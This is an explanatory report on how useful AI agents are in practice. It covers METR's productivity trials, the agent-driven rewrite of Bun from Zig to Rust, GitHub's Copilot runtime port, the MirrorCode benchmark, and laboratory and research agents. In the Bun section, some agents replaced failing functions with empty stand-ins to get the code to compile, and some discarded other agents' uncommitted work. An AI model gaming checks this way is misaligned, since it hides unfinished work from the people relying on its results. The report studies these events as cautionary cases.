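
Benchmark scores leave out the time people spend reading an agent's code, testing it and asking for corrections. METR has tried to measure the net effect with randomised trials. In one trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects in the first half of 2025. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

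The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. METR later reported that the developers had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points, which means they thought it had made them roughly 20% faster. The best models of the time could already resolve between 40% and 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

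The trial used tools that developers have long since replaced. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In the table, a minus sign means AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
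| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time. METR still believes that it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Others joined but withheld certain tasks, which 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they had done.

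Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. With AI, one takes 2 hours and the other 19. If both tasks enter the trial, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 21, a saving of almost half. But the developer may leave out the first task rather than risk spending 20 hours on a job that AI could do in two. The measured saving would then be 5%. One participant described avoiding tasks for this reason.

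METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tasks without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, could not reliably say how long a task had taken. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change since early 2025.

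A reanalysis of the same data partly supports METR's explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the developers mostly withheld tasks of that kind, the average speedup would have been lower as a result. Reanalysis cannot measure the savings on the withheld tasks because they never entered the trial.

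METR's later work has used other methods, including a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers, managers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time but have little need for it.

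METR is cautious about even the lower figures because the developers in its first trial had been so wrong. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

The amount of code a company merges is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, but verbose code was one of the faults maintainers found in agents' fixes.

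In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot of a new kind of trial. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants could not withhold tasks and all of them had AI, which removes the main bias of the earlier trial. But without a comparison group working by hand, the pilot cannot show how much time either model saves over working without AI.

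## Rewriting Bun in another programming language

In SWE-CoWork, agents had to gather requirements from simulated colleagues. A team translating a working program into another programming language has a better source, because it can run the old program to see what the new one must do. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, about 535,000 lines of code, from Zig to Rust in 11 days.

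Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, for example on a server. It also installs packages, bundles source files and runs tests. Its command-line program gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator Sumner (2026) describes the rewrite, for which he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so his account also promotes his employer's product, but outsiders have been able to examine the code and its history.

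Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. In Zig, the programmer has to write code to release memory the program no longer needs. If the programmer forgets, the program uses more and more memory. If the program releases the same memory twice, or uses it after releasing it, it can crash. Bun was especially prone to these bugs because it mixes memory it manages itself with JavaScript values, which the JavaScript engine cleans up automatically. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

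Programmers have long distrusted rewrites. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, cites a 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. Without agents, he would have kept fixing the memory bugs one at a time.

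### Dividing the work among 64 agents

Sumner decided to translate the code as literally as possible and leave improvements for later. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second document. Sumner read both documents.

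He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it against the old file and the guides, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers had their own contexts, without the first agent's reasoning, and their only job was to find what was wrong with the code. In one case, new code handed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, after Rust had already released it automatically. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the double release.

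The agents also disrupted each other's work. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside everyone's unfinished changes, and another soon discarded uncommitted work. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy of the repository, so Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each sharing one copy. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of it worked yet.

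The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which became the next list of tasks. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. When something went wrong, he generally changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

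### The old program as a specification

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. The agents' last list of tasks was the failing tests. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, then merged the new code. He reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

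*What's in a codebase?* argues that a program's code is the most faithful specification of the product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. An agent translating a file of Bun could read every decision in the old version, including those nobody remembered making.

The tests also suited the rewrite better than those in SWE-bench, some of which require particular function names. Bun's tests use the program from the outside, so they can accept any internal structure as long as the program behaves correctly.

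Each old file also had one new counterpart, so dozens of agents could work at once. But parts translated separately may not fit together. When the programmer vjeux used Claude to translate a Pokémon battle simulator from JavaScript to Rust, the code compiled but contained shortcuts and duplicate data structures that did not work together. Sumner's guides gave all the agents the same rules for such choices.

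A stricter check is to compare the two programs' output directly. The developer who moved part of the Ladybird browser from C++ to Rust required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output at two stages of processing (quoted in Willison, 2026). He chose each step himself, through hundreds of small prompts, and the port produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks. Bun's agents worked much faster with less direction, but their check covered only the behavior that the tests exercised.

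Up to the merge, the agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If it replaced three years of engineering work, that is $55,000 per year. The $165,000 leaves out Sumner's own time and the work after the merge. It may also leave out a colleague's time. Sumner attributes the port to one engineer, but *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior* (2026) names Dylan Conway as a second developer.

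### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 defects that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified example:

```
assert(add_file(f) == expected)         // Zig
debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)  // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always runs the line, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive. That version therefore never added the file, which in some cases broke a feature that updates web pages during development. The developers' debug version worked.

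Another defect came from a temporary number that an agent put in as a placeholder. It lowered the number of file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. This also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from Zig. A literal translation preserves bugs unless the new language's compiler rejects them.

A test can also fail because the program has improved. One of Bun's tests gives it a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passes only if Bun reports an error. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test.

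Sumner measured speed separately from the tests and found the new version about 2% to 5% faster. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes, but the team had also improved its tools for finding leaks, so Rust does not account for the whole drop. The new version also fixes 128 old bugs, though Rust may not account for all of those fixes either.

*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs, then deliberately introduces defects to see whether the tests catch them. Any defect the tests miss reveals a gap in the test suite, although nobody can introduce every kind of mistake.

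### Objections to a million-line merge

The port added just over a million lines in a single pull request, more than anyone could review properly. Danjou argues in *I shipped Rust, I can't write Rust* that merging so much at once amounts to hoping that it works. He moved his own tool from Python to Rust one command at a time.

Sumner replies that he reviewed the process. He checked that the reviewing agents caught real discrepancies and enforced the guides, and he read much of the code alongside the original. This is a reasonable way to review work on such a scale, but the same model wrote and reviewed the code and may have missed the same errors in both roles, so the tests were a more independent check.

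A more specific objection came the day after the merge, when someone reported that the code failed basic checks by Miri, a tool that looks for *undefined behaviour*. These are operations that break the language's rules, so the compiler does not guarantee their results. A program with such faults can pass every test and still fail after a compiler update. Sumner's team has since run Miri on a growing part of the code and completed 11 rounds of AI security review. In July about 4% of the Rust code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot fully check memory use, so Rust's guarantees did not yet cover all of Bun. Sumner points out that programmers could not simply search for the risky places in the Zig code because it had no such marker, which answers the charge that the port made things worse.

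*My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, by Zig's creator, Kelley, looks at Sumner's habits instead. Kelley recalls that when Sumner joined the Zig community, he rushed into problems he was not yet equipped to solve, and his engineering was mediocre as a result. Kelley considers this a healthy way to learn. If haste caused many of Bun's bugs, a new language would remove only those that its compiler can detect. Sumner does not blame Zig either, and notes that other Zig users don't have Bun's problems.

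It is harder to test whether people can maintain the result. METR's maintainers often rejected agents' fixes for poor quality even when the fixes passed the tests. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust code, because the two closely resemble each other. This helps his existing team most. A newcomer who knows Rust will find code organised like a Zig program, and the team still has to rewrite much of it in more idiomatic Rust.

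Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison confirmed this independently in July. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code relies on still work, but weaker evidence that the rest does.

### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub took an approach closer to Danjou's when it rewrote the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent. Toub (2026), the Microsoft engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

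| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Merged as | 1 pull request | 128 pull requests |

Toub's team replaced one component at a time, and the old and new parts ran together until the rewrite was finished. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team combined automated tests with human review. According to Engineer's Codex, the team shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. If a release caused a problem, the developers had only a few recent replacements to check.

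This method requires temporary code to connect the two halves. Sumner rejected it for that reason, based on his experience with an earlier manual port. Speed also strengthened his case, since a project can more easily pause other work for 11 days than for three months. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as saying that GitHub's team kept adding features throughout.

The description "one engineer" is again incomplete. Toub put his own time at about three weeks, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. No person read all 800,000 lines, though. The new runtime was three to six times as fast in GitHub's benchmarks, and faster still when it ran inside another program. Bun gained much less speed, probably because Zig was already fast.

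Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss an old system's hidden behaviour. Gradual releases help because users can notice missing behaviour while the developers still remember the change.

### MirrorCode

The agents in both projects could read the old code. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, the agent has no access to the original code and works from the running program and its documentation, as in ProgramBench. The benchmark's 25 programs include file compressors, interpreters for programming languages and tools for biology.

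The new program must produce exactly the same text as the original in hundreds or thousands of tests. If the agent could see all of them, it could store the expected answers in a table and look them up. Epoch AI therefore hides an average of 34% of the tests. It also runs the finished program on a separate system without the original, so the new program cannot call the old one. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

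Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is a failure under the benchmark's rule, though most users would never notice the difference. One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

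The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when MirrorCode launched in June 2026, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Those results do not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved. Its current leaderboard excludes the smallest programs, leaving 15, each in two programming languages. Agents get three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt.

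Most of the original programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs for which there were no signs of memorisation and failed on some for which there were, which suggests that memorisation does not explain most of the results. Epoch AI keeps three programs private as a further check.

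## Agents that run laboratory experiments

An agent in a laboratory may wait a day for one result, and each test uses up material, whereas an agent that rebuilds a program can compare its version with the original thousands of times using only computing power. Two samples of the same mixture may also give different readings, so one bad result is weaker evidence than a failed software test. Robots were running experiments long before language models could direct them, but a language model can take a request in ordinary language, read about the method and write the robot's instructions.

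### Coscientist

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, describe Coscientist, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4. The user types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". A copy of GPT-4 called the Planner then works through the task in the usual agent loop, with four commands:

- GOOGLE passes a question to another language model, which searches the web and returns an answer.
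- DOCUMENTATION finds relevant passages in the equipment's manuals.
- PYTHON runs calculations in a container isolated from the rest of the computer.
- EXPERIMENT runs a program on the equipment, or gives a person a procedure to follow by hand.

The documentation search converts each section of a manual into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the Planner's question, and returns the closest matches. The search mattered because the equipment included a heater–shaker, a device that warms and mixes samples, released after GPT-4's training data ended.

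In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon-based molecules. A pipetting robot held a plate of stock solutions and a second plate for the reactions. The stock solutions included one starting material specific to each reaction, several possible partners for those materials, two catalysts and two bases.

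Coscientist searched the web for suitable reaction conditions and proportions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a heater–shaker function, so Coscientist looked up the function in the manual and corrected the program, which then ran successfully. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction, but this does not show that the reactions were efficient.

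People supplied the solutions and moved the plates by hand but, according to Boiko and colleagues, made none of the decisions. In a simpler test, Coscientist had to identify three coloured liquids from light measurements and needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light. It also wrote a program that a remote commercial laboratory used to analyse a caffeine sample. The program ran without errors, but the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample.

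For the "successful reaction optimization" also mentioned in the paper's abstract, GPT-4 had up to 20 attempts to find the conditions with the highest yield. The researchers looked up each yield in a published dataset instead of running new reactions. GPT-4 did better than a standard optimisation method. It may have seen the data in training, although the researchers doubt this because its first guesses were often poor. Because looking up a yield is immediate and gives the same result every time, the test left out the delay and noise of real experiments.

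*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, credits Coscientist and a similar agent, ChemCrow, with closing parts of the experimental loop in a restricted setting, but not with being general scientists that can work unattended.

### ChemCrow's tools and its two kinds of grader

ChemCrow relies more on specialist software. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) built it by connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools designed by experts. Some search the literature, others calculate molecular properties or predict reactions, and one connects to a robotic laboratory. The agent uses them in a ReAct loop, so it can look up or calculate facts that GPT-4 alone would have to recall. It planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

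Chemists and GPT-4 both graded answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 without tools. The chemists gave ChemCrow 9.24 out of 10 and plain GPT-4 4.79, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. The preprint *ChemCrow* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 grader could not tell clearly wrong GPT-4 answers from ChemCrow's, probably because plain GPT-4's answers were fluent and looked complete, and the grader lacked the knowledge to spot their errors. A model without tools is a poor grader of answers to chemistry problems it cannot solve.

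### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to use GPT-5 to improve a process over many rounds of real experiments, which neither of the earlier agents had done. They published the results in February 2026. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the project, which aimed to lower the cost of making protein without living cells.

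*Cell-free protein synthesis* uses lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, including the machinery that builds proteins. The laboratory adds DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with an energy source, salts and other reagents. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate the yield from its brightness.

GPT-5 chose the reagents and their amounts. Each plate had 384 small wells, with four for each of 78 mixtures and the rest for standards and controls. A program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, for example because a reagent was unavailable. Ginkgo's robots then filled the plates, incubated them, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

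| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results or examples |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra reagents GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better lysate and DNA, a computer, internet access, more data and a paper on the best existing mixture |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
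| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

The six rounds took six months and 480 plates. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures in total, slightly more than the sum of the rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures for the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues give these figures as totals for the whole project.

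The best mixture produced protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, up from 2.39. These figures come from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. The six best mixtures all produced protein for $422 to $470 per gram in these tests, so the improvement does not depend on one lucky measurement.

### Where the saving came from

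GPT-5 produced only part of the saving. For the comparison, Smith and colleagues took the old mixture's cost and yield from the paper that introduced it, so the two mixtures used different batches of lysate. More than 90% of the old mixture's cost came from lysate and DNA. The best new mixtures contained less of both, but the methods section lists these lower amounts as the default for every reaction, so GPT-5 probably did not choose them.

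A litre of the best new mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one. At the old yield, the cheaper mixture would have cut the cost of a gram of protein from $698 to about $535. The higher yield accounts for the rest of the drop to $422. GPT-5's choice of reagents probably helped to raise the yield, but the better lysate and DNA that Ginkgo's staff introduced before round 4 may have helped too. The cost of the reagents, which GPT-5 chose, fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein.

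The laboratory would have to test the old mixture with the new lysate and DNA to separate these effects. The large improvement in round 4 cannot separate them, because GPT-5 also gained internet access, more data and the earlier paper in that round. The further gains in rounds 5 and 6 are better evidence that GPT-5 learned from the experiments. It had also suggested several ingredients of the old mixture before it received the paper, which shows some useful knowledge of the chemistry.

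Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robot protocols and prepared and loaded the materials. After GPT-5 reported in its first notes that identical wells gave very different results, people tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them. Before these changes, the standard deviation among identical wells could exceed 40% of the average. With four wells, the uncertainty in the average would then be about 20%, enough to hide a 10% improvement. The changes reduced the typical standard deviation to 17%, which lowered the uncertainty to about 8.5%.

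Two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every well received only glucose and ribose, so the plate produced no protein. Smith and colleagues cite the two plates as evidence that such errors were rare. But the count leaves out designs that the checking program rejected, and the researchers had to generate twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the checks.

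GPT-5 also explained its results. In round 6, mixtures with the compound spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine's stabilising effect on the protein-building machinery. But GPT-5 had not assigned spermidine at random, so mixtures that contained it may also have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues say such explanations are plausible but need further experiments. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can run a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and still give an unsupported explanation.

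The result may not apply to other proteins either. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Everyone who wrote the paper is a current or former employee of the two companies.

### Checking instructions before a robot acts

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols so that GPT-5 could work mainly on the mixtures. Agents that write protocols have had mixed results. *LabApprentice* (2026) reports that in another automated chemistry laboratory, experts judged only 24.9% of 607 protocols sent by agents to be executable.

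A bad protocol can cause a robot arm to hit a container, or combine chemicals that release heat or toxic gas. Coscientist runs code in an isolated software container, which protects the computer from faulty code but does not stop that code from sending a harmful instruction to a robot. An agent can also make it easier for someone to produce a dangerous substance on purpose. ChemCrow includes safety checks for this reason, and Boiko and colleagues withheld Coscientist's full code.

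An agent restored from a saved state may repeat a step of an experiment, just as it may repeat a payment. If the robot lost its connection after adding acid to half the wells in a plate, the agent could add acid to those wells again. The system therefore needs a reliable record of what the robot has done, and perhaps a way to inspect the plate.

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes VERID, a Google research prototype. VERID maintains a digital model of a laboratory robot's workbench, including the arm's position and the amount of liquid in each well. Before sending an instruction, it checks for problems such as collisions, unsuitable containers and attempts to draw liquid from an empty well. It also keeps video and a log of the robot's actions. Researchers still review the plans and supervise the robot.

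Other laboratories also keep people involved. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an agent at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that translates a researcher's goals into robot instructions and checks its own work, but still needs an expert. Even round-the-clock laboratories depend on graduate students who fix the robots remotely, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

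### Robin's drug candidate

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built Robin to propose treatments for a disease, suggest ways to test them and analyse the results. People carry out the experiments, so Robin does not have to control robots. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin combines three agents. Crow and Falcon search the scientific literature, and Finch analyses data. Robin first reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned the *retinal pigment epithelium*, a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensitive cells, partly by swallowing the debris that the light-sensitive cells shed. Robin suggested looking for drugs that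 make the epithelium swallow more debris.

Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way. The researchers tested the top five candidates, one of which was a combination of two drugs. The compound Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The most effective was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

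Robin was less autonomous than the term "multi-agent system" suggests. It almost always used its tools in the same order, so the researchers replaced the coordinating agent with a fixed program. Finch, Robin's analysis agent, still wrote and ran its own code in a ReAct loop, but it relied heavily on prompts written by experts.

Finch's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, more than four times the 1.75-fold increase found in a human analysis of the same data. An analyst must decide which recorded particles are single, living cells, and these choices can affect the result. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues report that there was very little of it, so this step cannot explain the gap. Robin can run Finch ten times and combine the results, which reduces random variation but would not remove a mistake that most of the runs share.

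Ripasudil's advantage over Y-27632 is also uncertain, because the researchers used it at five times the concentration. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need other doses and longer incubation times.

The experiment used a laboratory line of retinal cells and fluorescent beads. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensitive cells, which are closer to what retinal cells swallow in the eye, but the researchers chose beads because they were available. Ripasudil made the cells take up more beads over a few hours. The preprint describes the drug as a "novel treatment", although the experiment did not test whether it helps cells clear real debris or whether clearing more debris would slow the disease in patients.

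Nature published the work in May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), a post that FutureHouse later updated, reports that by then the team had also tested the approach in retinal cells grown from human stem cells. This makes it less likely that the effect was specific to the original cell line. Nature Asia notes that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

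The novelty of the idea is also disputed. Ripasudil and Y-27632 both block an enzyme called ROCK. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 increased uptake in retinal cells, and another group had already tested ripasudil against inflammation in such cells. That group's paper, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, mentions that this inflammation can contribute to macular degeneration. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran reports that Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist not involved in Robin, thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. Both can be right, because Robin combined published findings into a proposal that may not have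 appeared in print before.

### A-Lab's disputed materials

Software can also misidentify the product of an experiment that robots carried out correctly. This was the central issue in a dispute over A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic materials. A-Lab used several machine learning tools to plan syntheses and interpret measurements. It was not mainly a language model agent, but its case is relevant to any agent that interprets measurements.

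A-Lab's robots mix and heat powders, then direct X-rays at the product. The atoms in a crystal scatter the rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with the one expected for the target material to determine whether the synthesis worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't. According to Chemistry World, the team reported in Nature in 2023 that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days.

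In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all the reported materials, including two made with human help, and concluded that none were new. They found that A-Lab had misidentified most of them and the others were already known.

The most common problem concerned the order of atoms in a crystal. If a crystal contains two metals, each metal has its own positions in an ordered version, while the two share the same positions at random in a disordered version. A-Lab took its targets from a database that contained only ordered versions. It could therefore make a disordered version that chemists already knew and report it as a new, ordered material.

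X-ray patterns often show whether the two metals are ordered, because ordering can add small peaks. But if the metals have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered patterns may be impossible to tell apart. Leeman and colleagues estimated that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They argued that even when the target matches the pattern well, researchers must check whether known materials match it equally well.

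Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In *Author Correction*, published by Nature in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain that by "novel" they had meant new to A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, which originally referred to "novel materials", is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

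The team also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming A-Lab's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this analysis, but it still conflicts with Leeman and colleagues' finding that A-Lab had misidentified most of its products. Further analysis of the same patterns may not settle every case, because some ordered and disordered materials produce X-ray patterns that look alike.

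Google's VERID made a similar mistake but caught it during the project. In a search for molecules that bind to the protein myoglobin, it seemed to find a better candidate. Once the experiment included controls, which show what signal appears without real binding, they revealed that the candidate did not recognise myoglobin at all. 张 reports that VERID then changed its design rules and got better results in the next round.

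## Agents that write research reports: The AI Scientist and Kosmos

The AI Scientist, a system for machine learning research, also decides what its results mean and what to publish, which people did for the laboratory agents. It proposes an idea, tests it, writes a paper about the results and reviews that paper. All its experiments run on computers, so it needs neither robots nor people to carry them out. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at two universities introduced it in *The AI Scientist* (2024). A second version followed in 2025, and Nature published an account of both in March 2026.

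### From idea to finished paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how The AI Scientist works. A language model first proposes ideas within a field the user has chosen. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis, an experiment plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, in up to ten rounds and drops ideas that closely resemble published work.

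In the first version, the user supplies a template, a working program that trains a simple model. A coding assistant edits the template to carry out up to five experiments. If an experiment crashes, the assistant receives the error message and has up to four more tries.

The second version writes its own program and explores a branching tree of variants, each with its own code, results and plots. If the code crashes or a model checking the plots finds a fault, such as a missing legend, the system marks the variant as faulty and may try to repair it later. The work has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and *ablations*, which remove one part of a method at a time to measure what it contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the variant that the next stage will start from.

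The system then fills in a conference template from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite. Finally, a separate program, the Automated Reviewer, has a language model write five reviews and combine them into a decision to accept or reject.

### What a grader would have to decide

A test suite can check a bug fix within minutes, but no program can do the same for most papers. One reason is that truth, novelty and importance are separate questions. A careful measurement may only confirm a well-known effect, a surprising result may be caused by a bug, and many results that are both true and new are never used. The best way to check whether a result is true is to repeat the experiment. Whether it is new depends on everything published before, including papers that describe the same idea in other words. Its importance depends on what other researchers do with it, which may take years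 to become clear.

Research is easier to grade when researchers can reduce their goal to a number. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that beat the best published results on three mathematics problems by submitting solutions to a hidden scoring program, though people still had to choose a number worth improving. Most papers have no such number, so peer reviewers, experts who read and score a manuscript before publication, usually grade them.

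### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by the second version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop covered the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. Its organisers and the conference's leaders had agreed to the test. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

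One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. The researchers withdrew the successful paper because they had decided in advance to withdraw every AI-generated submission.

Sakana AI calls this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process". The standard was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

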